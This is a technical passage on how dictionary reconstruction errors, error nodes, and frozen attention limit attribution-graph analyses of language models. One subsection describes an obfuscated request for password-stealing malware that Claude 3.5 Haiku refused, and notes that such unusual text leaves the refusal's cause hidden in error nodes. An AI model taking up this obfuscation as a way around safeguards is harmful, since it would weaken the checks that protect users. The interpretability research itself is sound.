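The FVU compares squared lengths, so it makes errors look small. At an FVU of 0.2, a typical error is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ times as long as the centred activation $x-\mu$. If the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, the centred reconstruction typically points about 27 degrees away from the centred activation. Even at an FVU of 0.05, a typical error is about 0.22 times as long as the centred activation.

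The FVU is also an average over tokens. Suppose the squared error is 0.1 times the variance on nine tokens out of ten and 1.1 times the variance on the tenth. The FVU is again 0.2, but the dictionary does worse than a constant guess on one token in ten, and a claim about a single prompt may depend on such a token.

A further problem is that the FVU ignores direction. To a first approximation, an error $e$ changes a logit by

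$$\Delta \approx g^{T}e = \|g\|\,\|e\|\cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which shows how fast the logit rises as the activation moves in each direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the error. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cosine between $g$ and a randomly chosen direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2500}$, or 0.02. An error that points straight along $g$ therefore changes the logit about 50 times as much as a typical random error of the same length.

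### What the error does to the output

For this reason, researchers also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how its predictions change. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The added loss is the increase in cross-entropy loss caused by this replacement. If it is 0.1, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about 10%.

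SAEs with similar FVU can add quite different amounts of loss. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently added more loss than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. This makes sense because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers wrote, while an MLP output is only one addition to it.

Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage called loss recovered. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses a common version, in which a score of 1 means that the original loss is fully restored and 0 means that the loss is as bad as when one sets the activation to zero:

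$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

In an invented example, the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.5 and the loss with a zero activation is 12.0. The loss-recovered score is 95%, even though the added loss of 0.5 means the right token has lost 39% of its probability on average. If the baseline is the average activation instead of zero, and the loss there is 5.0, the same dictionary scores only 83%. A loss-recovered figure therefore needs its baseline stated with it, and the added loss is usually easier to interpret.

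The loss depends only on the token that came next. A reconstruction could scramble the probabilities of all the other tokens and leave the loss unchanged. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence catches this, since it compares the original distribution $P$ with the new distribution $Q$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

*ScopeSAE* (2026) compares five types of dictionary at the same sparsity setting, and its results show how these measures can conflict. Only the relative sizes of the KL values matter here.

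| Dictionary | Normalised squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

TopK reconstructs the activation best, but RouteSAE stays closest to the original model's predictions. ScopeSAE, the paper's own method, lowers the loss, meaning the model predicts text better with the reconstruction than with the original activation, but it also has a high KL divergence. According to the paper, ScopeSAE discards parts of the activation that do not help prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token and away from the original distribution.

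That may be useful for making good predictions, but it is a drawback when explaining the original model. If the original gives "DAG" a probability of 40% and the reconstruction raises it to 60%, the dictionary explains a more confident prediction than the model made.

### Figures for recent dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. It had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had a higher error, 21.7%, even though it had 30 million features and 235 active per token.

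If these percentages are FVUs, typical errors are 0.34 and 0.47 times as long as the centred MLP outputs. But a normalised error may instead be divided by the mean squared length of the output without first subtracting the mean, which gives a lower figure whenever the mean is not zero. For example, if the mean accounted for half of the average squared length, a normalised error of 11.5% would correspond to an FVU of 23%. Anyone using these numbers in an error budget should therefore first check which divisor was used.

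Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% top-token agreement for the largest 18-layer CLT only on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude "boring" tokens. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, since this filter removes the easiest cases. The CLT also replaced every MLP at once in this test, so the result is not comparable with the added loss from inserting a single SAE.

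Agreement on the top token is a coarse measure. A prompt counts as a failure if "DAG" falls from 45% to 41% and another token rises to 42%, but as a success if "DAG" falls from 79% to 35% and no other token overtakes it.

Outside Anthropic, the most extensive recent set of dictionaries is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with CLTs for the two smallest. Most of the single-layer dictionaries were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active features per token. McDougall and colleagues plot the FVU against the number of active features, which is the right way to present it because a dictionary can nearly always reduce its error by using more features.

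One SAE in the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, an individual's upload to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains 97.2% of the variance (an FVU of 0.028). But it uses an average of 1,151 active features to describe a vector of 1,536 numbers. Since 1,536 suitable features could reproduce any such vector exactly, the low FVU is very weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's concepts.

### Comparing the error with random errors

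A fixed dictionary always makes the same error on the same activation, so strictly speaking the error is never random. An error budget depends on whether the error behaves like noise across different inputs, unrelated to both the activation and what later layers respond to.

Gurnee (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors affect a model's output more than random errors of the same size. He replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, first with their SAE reconstructions and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the output distribution 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, as measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

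The ratio for the residual stream stayed above 2 when Gurnee changed only a single token. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens may reinforce each other while random ones cancel out, but that would not explain this result.

This is good evidence that SAE errors do not point in arbitrary directions, but weaker evidence that they are unusually harmful, because the baseline was easy to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and later layers presumably respond most to the directions with the most variation. A vector drawn at random from the whole space lies mostly outside those directions, so it probably affects later layers less.

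Follow-up work in 2024 used harder baselines. According to Engels and colleagues, the gap disappears if the random error points along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) scaled SAE errors to various lengths and measured the KL divergence at each. The divergence stayed nearly flat for short errors, then rose roughly linearly. For ordinary SAEs, the curves lay close to those of a random baseline that accounts for the covariance of the activations.

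The result was different for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, sometimes along with its activations. Their errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, but the effect increased sharply beyond that. An error can therefore be harmless at its original size but damaging when enlarged. This could matter for interventions, which move activations away from the point where the error was measured, though the experiment lengthened the errors themselves and did not test feature interventions.

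So the claim that SAE errors are exceptionally damaging did not hold up for ordinary SAEs, but the errors still do not look like harmless noise. The difference between two activations reflects a difference in what the model represents, so an error that resembles such a difference could change what the model goes on to compute.

### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues took the more direct approach of trying to predict the error from the activation. They used 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, the regressions would explain none of its variance.

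The first regressions predicted only the squared length of each error. They explained between 70% and 95% of its variance across the SAEs, so an activation contains a good deal of information about how badly the dictionary will reconstruct it.

Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, is harder. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ to make $Bx$ as close as possible to the error $x-\hat{x}$, and $Bx$ explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. The share was lower for dictionaries with more features and for those with more active features. They found that $B$ was not mostly reversing shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to underestimate feature activations.

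What remains after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction is the nonlinear part of the error:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x}+Bx\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of the variance of $x$ that the sum explains. If a dictionary has an FVU of 0.2 and a linear map predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear FVU is 0.1.

The linear and nonlinear parts seem to have different origins. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains many features that the dictionary has not learned yet. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well, and its features were less interpretable. The nonlinear part still matters, because it contributed to the added loss in proportion to its size.

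Larger dictionaries may not eliminate the nonlinear error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. They hypothesize that this pattern continues for still larger dictionaries. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful search reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the model reduced it more.

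Adding the linear part, $Bx$, to the reconstruction reduces the measured error but does not explain much, because $B$ is a large matrix with no named parts. The skip connections in Gemma Scope 2 raise a similar issue. They add a learned linear map from an MLP's input to its output alongside the transcoder's features, and McDougall and colleagues found that this lowers the FVU at a given sparsity. They argue that it also makes attributions cleaner, because the features no longer have to approximate the linear part of the MLP. That seems plausible, but part of the drop in FVU then comes from output reproduced by a matrix instead of by interpretable features.

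### Information in the error

Later experiments also suggest that the missing part contains something useful. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) used reconstruction errors to predict when an image classifier would make mistakes. Its SAE left 26.2% of the variance unexplained, and a method based on these errors reached an AUROC of 0.73. The AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so pure noise would score 0.5.

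For comparison, principal component analysis was used to keep only the 256 directions along which the activations vary most. This left slightly more variance unexplained, 27.8%, but the unexplained part predicted failures better, with an AUROC of 0.77. The size of an error was again a poor guide to its content. It is unclear how far this carries over from an image classifier to a language model.

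Researchers can replace each dictionary error in a language model with its average over many prompts. If the error were the same on every input, this would change nothing. In 2025, researchers did this in Gemma 2 2B for the residual-stream errors at the last token in all but the final two layers. They used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". The model's preference for the right verb form fell to about 13% of normal, on a scale where zero is its preference with every node at its average value.

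Restoring the 25 most important features in each of two later layers recovered most of the preference. The model may therefore have been using the errors to compute those features, although the experiment does not rule out other routes.

### Why more tokens do not remove it

An FVU of 0.2 does not mean that an edge or an intervention effect is uncertain by 20%. To get from one to the other, researchers need to know how the error changes the particular quantity they are claiming something about. Let $\delta(x)$ be that change on input $x$, such as the difference between the drop in the "DAG" logit that a dictionary-based calculation predicts and the drop in the original model. Over a set of prompts, we can split it into an average and a remainder:

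$$\delta(x_i) = \beta + \eta_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(x_i) \approx \beta \pm \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the remainders $\eta_i$ and the prompts are independent. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 1.0, both invented. With 100 prompts, the average error is 0.3 ± 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.3 ± 0.01. The scatter shrinks, but the predicted drop is still too large by 0.3. The extra prompts are useful only if someone also measures the drop in the original model, because they then give a precise estimate of the bias, which can go into the budget as a correction with its own uncertainty.

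A single correction may not be enough because the error depends on the input. If $\delta$ averages +0.5 for company names and −0.5 for government agencies, a sample with equal numbers of both gives a bias of zero, even though the dictionary is biased for each group. The researchers should estimate the bias on the kind of prompt the claim covers and check whether it varies with anything they can record, including the length of the reconstruction error on each prompt.

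Nor can we assume that several dictionaries will cancel out each other's errors. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones, to the extent that multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a constant gives a good prediction of a large one's. If $m$ dictionaries each contribute a standard uncertainty $u$ to a claim, and the correlation between any two of their errors is $r$, their average has the uncertainty

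$$u_{\text{mean}} = u\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)r}$$

Averaging four dictionaries would halve the uncertainty if their errors were independent, but would reduce it by only 8% if the errors had a correlation of $r = 0.8$. Engels and colleagues compared the sizes of the errors, not their effects on a claim, so $r$ has to be measured experimentally for each claim.

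## What do error nodes leave unexplained in an attribution graph?

An attribution graph has an error node for each MLP output at each token position. The outgoing edges of an error node are as exact as those of a feature, so we can calculate how much the error at a given layer pushed "say DAG" up or down. But nobody knows what the error vector represents, and every path traced back to it stops there.

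Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph error nodes leave unexplained. Completeness is roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. Replacement is how much of the output traces back to the prompt. A graph can score high on completeness and low on replacement.

### Influence over all paths

Both scores use the unsigned, rescaled edge weights that pruning relies on. For an edge from source $s$ to target $t$, this weight is

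$$\bar A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|A_{s'\to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The matrix $\bar A$ covers paths with one edge, $\bar A^2$ covers paths with two, and so on. The total over all paths is the influence matrix

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I-\bar A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only run forward through the model, so the series ends after finitely many terms. Multiplying $I + \bar A + \bar A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - \bar A$ leaves $I$, which gives the formula on the right. The logit's row of $B$ contains the influence of every node on the output. If the graph includes several candidate outputs, one averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each candidate.

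The replacement score $R$ is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the logit $L$:

$$R = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{Li}$$

Every path starts at a token or an error node, because only these nodes have no inputs. The error nodes' total influence is $1-R$.

The completeness score $C$ is an average over the nodes that do have inputs. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from errors, and $w_t$ the node's influence on the logit, with $w = 1$ for the logit itself. Then

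$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here is an invented graph with one token, "Digital", and two features. The token activates a "Digital" feature, which activates a "say DAG" feature, and both features have edges to the logit.

| Target | Input from token | From "Digital" | From "say DAG" | From errors | Influence on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.52 |
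| "Say DAG" | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

The "Digital" feature has an influence of 0.1 through its direct edge and $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ through "say DAG", or 0.52 in total. The token's influence is therefore $0.52 \times 0.8$, which gives a replacement score of 0.42. The completeness score is

$$C = \frac{1\times 0.7 + 0.6\times 0.7 + 0.52\times 0.8}{1+0.6+0.52} \approx 0.72$$

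Error nodes supply at most 30% of the input to any node, yet 58% of the influence on the output starts in an error node. This happens because error nodes contribute at each step of a path, so their share accumulates. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from other nodes, 51% remains free of errors after three steps and 26% after six.

Path length connects the two scores. Imagine walking backwards from the logit, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until you reach a token or an error. $R$ is the probability of ending at a token, and $1-C$ is the average chance of hitting an error per step. It follows that

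$$1-R = (1-C)\,\bar n$$

where $\bar n = \sum_t w_t$ is the average number of steps, 2.12 in this graph.

### Scores for real graphs

For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

At each step, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the per-layer transcoders leave almost the same share to error nodes. But by the relation above, a backward walk averages about 2.0 steps in the CLT's graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph, which accounts for most of the gap in replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues also report average path lengths from token to output of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. On their test set of 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders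 was the biggest methodological improvement, while adding features gave large but diminishing returns.

Merging steps, as the CLT did on the Zagreb prompt, tends to raise the replacement score whether or not the merging misrepresents the original model, so a higher score does not mean the CLT's graph is more faithful.

Pruning lowers the scores further, because Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors. They show the effect on another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

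| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to the default 55 costs 0.17 in completeness, but an analyst can recover this loss by opening the larger graph. The features there have activations, example texts and incoming edges like any others. No pruning setting can recover what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. An uncertainty budget should therefore list pruning losses and dictionary errors separately. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], does something similar by giving MLP errors and truncation errors their own nodes. (The pruning threshold may also change which path an analyst sees, but that is a question of stability.)

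Scores with the same name can also measure different things. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Neuronpedia's scores for subgraphs, which treat a feature as explained only if the analyst has put it in a group. A replacement score of 0.4 could then mean either that the dictionary missed most of the influence or that the analyst left interpretable features out of the groups.

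### A refusal that the graph could not trace

Average scores can be a poor guide to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing malware. The model refused, and the graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

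They did not find this surprising, because the text was very unlike typical prompts and a dictionary probably reconstructs such text badly. But it is a problem for safety work, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual. Analysts should at least report the scores for the graph their claim is based on, and say whether the errors are concentrated where the explanation should begin.

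A large error influence could be a useful warning sign. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) feeds the total and mean influence of the error nodes, along with many other graph properties, into a classifier for detecting mistakes in a language model's reasoning. This doesn't require anyone to interpret the errors.

### Why one minus the score is not an uncertainty

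When a graph's replacement score is 0.42, the remaining 0.58 is a share of unsigned influence. It is not an uncertainty, because it doesn't describe the spread of possible values for the measurand.

Suppose the "say DAG" feature receives +4.0 and −3.5 from other features and +0.5 from an error node, for a net input of 1.0. The error makes up 6% of the unsigned input but half of the net input. If the feature's threshold is 0.6, it would be inactive without the error. Suppose instead that two error nodes contribute +2.0 and −2.0. They add 4.0 to the unsigned total, but removing both would leave the feature's net input unchanged. The scores can therefore be high even when an error node determines whether a feature is active, and low even when the errors cancel out.

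Even without cancellation, a small share of influence can matter. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Features for the planned word carried a small share of the influence between the prompt and the output. They expected this because much of the influence probably goes through features that raise "a" and "an" alike. Yet setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". An error node with an equally small share of influence could also affect whether a model chooses "a" or "an".

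There is also some evidence that completeness and replacement scores can improve while a graph's predictions get worse. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over whole conversation turns and used them to build attribution graphs. As conversations got longer, both scores rose, but the correlation between edge weights and the measured effects of interventions fell. They attributed the fall to higher-order effects that accumulate in longer texts and that the edges leave out. An uncertainty calculated as one minus either score would therefore have shrunk as the edges became less reliable.

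So what is uncertain about an error node? Researchers know its vector on a given prompt, but not which concepts it carries or how it would change under an intervention. If $x$ is the MLP's input and an intervention changes it by $\delta$, the MLP's output changes by

$$y(x+\delta)-y(x) = \big[\hat y(x+\delta)-\hat y(x)\big] + \big[e(x+\delta)-e(x)\big]$$

The local replacement model holds the error constant, which amounts to setting the last bracket to zero.

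In the toy graph, errors supply 30% of the input to "say DAG". The graph and its scores are the same whether those errors carry information about the word "Digital" that the dictionary has no feature for, or information about "Group". But the two cases could differ when "Digital" is replaced with "National" in the prompt. If the errors carry information about "Digital", they would change too, and the word would account for up to all of the input instead of about 70%. If they carry information about "Group", they might hardly change.

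### A range for a group's share

The signed edges from error nodes are more useful than the scores for limiting a claim about what share of a feature's input comes from one source. In the earlier example, a feature for saying "DAG" receives 3.0 from "say DA" features, 1.5 from "Group", 0.9 from errors and −0.4 from everything else, so its total input is 5.0. Suppose we want to measure the share of this input that comes from "say DA" information, whether or not the dictionary has features for it. Some of that information may be in the error nodes.

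Let $G$ be the input from the group's known features, $h$ the total input, and $E_j$ the signed edge from error node $j$. If a fraction $\lambda_j$ of each error edge really belongs to the group, the group's share is

$$S = \frac{G+\sum_j \lambda_j E_j}{h}, \qquad 0\le\lambda_j\le 1$$

Suppose the 0.9 is the sum of two error edges, +1.2 and −0.3. The share is lowest if only the negative edge belongs to the group, at $(3.0-0.3)/5.0$ or 54%, and highest if only the positive edge does, at $(3.0+1.2)/5.0$ or 84%. Using the net value of 0.9 would give a range of 60% to 78%, which is too narrow. Assuming that the errors contain no "say DA" information gives the graph's figure of 60%.

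If we trust these limits and have no reason to prefer any value between them, the rectangular rule gives an estimate of 69% with a standard uncertainty of $15/\sqrt{3}$, or about 9 percentage points. This is a legitimate Type B evaluation, but only if each $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 1.

The group's true share may fall far outside the range of 54% to 84%, because one error vector can contain parts that push the target in opposite directions. The +1.2 edge could be the sum of +3.2 from "say DA" information and −2.0 from something else. The group would then supply 6.2 of an input of 5.0, or 124%, with other inputs bringing the total back down. If the −2.0 belongs to the group instead, its share is 20%. Even an error edge of zero could be the sum of two large parts that cancel.

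One can get a safer range by assuming that the group's part of the error, $p$, is at right angles to the rest of it, $e-p$. Then $p$ must lie on a sphere with $e$ as its diameter. If $g$ is the vector that the target reads with, the contribution of $p$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(g^Te-\|g\|\,\|e\|\big)\ \le\ g^Tp\ \le\ \tfrac12\big(g^Te+\|g\|\,\|e\|\big)$$

If an edge is 1.2 and the cosine between $g$ and $e$ is 0.2, the product $\|g\|\,\|e\|$ is 6.0, so the group's part could contribute anything from −2.4 to 3.6. This error node alone widens the group's share to between 12% and 132%, a range that is almost useless. The range also assumes that features are at right angles, which isn't exactly true of features in superposition.

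I would still report the narrower range, but only along with the assumption behind it. A larger dictionary allows a partial check of that assumption, because it may turn some of the error into identifiable features. We could then see whether those features belong to the group and whether they cancel. Reconstruction errors have been found to have structure, which is a reason to do this check instead of assuming that the unexplained part is spread evenly.

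### The missing attention term

Error nodes record what the dictionary failed to reproduce in the MLPs. They do not cover changes in attention, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. For one attention head, the output at position $q$ is

$$o_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k$$

where $\alpha_{qk}$ is the weight that position $q$ gives to position $k$, and $W_{OV}$ is the linear transformation that the head applies to whatever it copies. If the activations change slightly, the output changes by approximately

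$$\delta o_q \approx \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,\delta x_k + \sum_k \delta\alpha_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k$$

The graph includes only the first sum, so in the GUM's terms, the second is missing from the measurement model. This omission doesn't lower the completeness or replacement score, so both could be 1.0 for a graph that misses the main computation. Freezing the normalisation denominators causes a similar omission.

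The model completes the "Aunt Sally" text by induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. The graph shows the copying but doesn't show how the model finds the earlier occurrence.

An attention head turns its scores $s_k$ into weights with a softmax, $\alpha_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.9, and removing a feature from "Sally" lowers its score by 3. The weight falls to about 0.31, so the head copies about a third as much from "Sally" as before. A graph with frozen attention omits the effect of this change in the score.

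### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add part of the missing term. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that attends (the query) and the one it may attend to (the key):

$$s_{qk} = x_q^T\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

This method uses SAEs to write each stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Expanding the product gives pairs of terms, each with its own contribution to the attention score. Five of the nine kinds of pair include an error on at least one side, so this method also leaves some terms unexplained. It also calculates how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph, so an analyst can see which heads to examine.

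For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them. The researchers tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of roughly 3–10% of the heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

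Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads more than halved the number of heads needed to get the same effect. The suspected reason is that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Freezing attention can therefore make an effect look larger than it is in the original model, and it can also hide effects completely.

In another example, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow or, in a second version, whether it is red. In both versions, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly generic noun features and some "banana" features on the word "banana". These features did not explain why one version led to "Yes" and the other to "No". However, the edges were carried by different heads, with one set attending when the color matched the fruit and the other when it did not. An ordinary attribution graph adds all heads together, so it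 would not show this difference.

Adding the attention term makes other parts of the measurement model worse. The number of possible attention-head routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues need features at every layer to break up these routes. They first tried dictionaries for the attention layers, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. They settled on SAEs for the residual stream, which reconstruct better but make the edges through MLPs nonlinear. Those edges are approximations that may hold only very close to the original prompt.

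The method also explains attention scores rather than the final weights. A position can gain weight because its own score rises or because the scores of other positions fall, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions are important. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts and attribute the scores to those parts.

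Tracing attention does not remove the problem of error nodes. Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where an ordinary graph shows only that the model answered "B" because it attended to the "B" in the list. Their method traced this choice to "correct answer" features on 1945, which seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the relevant words in the question. They could not work out how the model combined these two sets of features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

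## How well do predictions from the graph match experiments on the original model?

A local replacement model matches the original model on the prompt it was built for, whatever mechanism the dictionary has learned. Researchers therefore have to test the mechanism by making the same change inside both models and comparing the results. For example, if the graph implies that suppressing "Digital" weakens "say DAG" and lowers the logit, they check whether this happens in the original model and whether the drop is as large as predicted.

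### What constrained patching tests

A CLT feature is awkward to change in the original model because it writes to many layers. Subtracting its decoder vectors at every layer as the model runs could count some of its effect twice, because what it writes at layer 2 may already cause part of what its decoder vector for layer 3 represents.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

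1. Choose a feature, a new activation for it and a range of layers.
2. Using activations from the normal run, calculate what each MLP output in the range would be with the feature's contribution changed.
3. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values and attention patterns fixed as before. MLPs after the range respond freely.

The same weights produce a direct edge and its measured effect, so the two almost have to agree, and they must agree if the intervention's layer range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as the drop in "say DAG" when researchers suppress "Digital".

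The range also limits which knock-on effects can occur. The "Analytics" features affect the logit mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond. If the range includes those layers, their MLP outputs can no longer respond, and the intervention should lose much of its effect on the logit even though the role of "Analytics" hasn't changed. Iterative patching includes these effects by recalculating the features inside the range, but errors can accumulate through the repeated encoding and decoding.

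A small or absent effect can also be evidence for the graph. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words about sport and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either path greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as we would expect if the paths are parallel.

Predicting the model's exact output is harder. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36+59 and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had worked out the last digit from 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the path for the last digit from the path for the rough size of the sum, but it could not be relied on to predict the exact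 answer.

### Ranks, directions and sizes

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the downstream features changed. They compared these changes with the removed feature's influence on each downstream feature over all paths in the graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

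This is good evidence that influence helps to select features worth testing. It is much weaker evidence about the size of an effect, because a Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. If a graph predicts drops of 1, 2 and 3 and the measured drops are 0.01, 0.02 and 5, the correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if every measured drop were ten times smaller.

In this test, influence is a share of unsigned, rescaled edge weight, while the measured effect is a fraction of the target's normal activation, so the two have different units. Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of the effect, so a graph that predicted an increase where the activation fell could still score well. Many pairs also have direct edges, which the experiment nearly always confirms, so the correlation for indirect effects alone may be lower than 0.72.

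A second test measured mechanistic faithfulness more directly. The researchers made the same change to an activation in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Across other starting layers and kinds of change, the cosine similarity was around 0.6 to 0.8.

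These two numbers fit together. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the original model, $\hat\Delta$ the change in the local replacement model, $r$ the ratio of their lengths and $\theta$ the angle between them. If we normalise by the squared length of $\Delta$, then

$$\frac{\|\hat\Delta-\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = 1+r^2-2r\cos\theta$$

If the predicted and actual changes have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8, they point about 37 degrees apart. The squared error is then 0.4 times the squared length of the actual change, which makes the error 0.63 times as long as the actual change. Shrinking the prediction to the best length, 0.8 times the actual length ($r = 0.8$), would lower the relative squared error only from 0.4 to 0.36. The published figures are averages, so this is a rough picture, but it suggests that the disagreement after one layer is mainly about direction, which rescaling cannot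 correct.

Over several layers, the predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, while errors in size can become very large. The suspected reason is that the original model rescales its activations through normalisation, whereas the local replacement model freezes the normalisation denominators, so a change can keep growing. The cosines for per-layer transcoders were broadly similar to those for the CLT.

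Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but their errors in predicting the size of an effect grew more over the layers, and the directions they predicted seemed slightly worse too. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions about interventions. Attention was frozen in both models, so the figures leave out any disagreement that changes in attention would cause.

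### How the choice of layer and strength biases an estimate

Ameisen and colleagues usually used the layer range with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a feature can affect the output at all, but it overestimates the typical effect.

Suppose a feature has no effect on average in any of five layer ranges, but the measured drop in the logit varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently in each range. An analyst who picks the largest drop on each prompt will find an average drop of about 0.58. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the range on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

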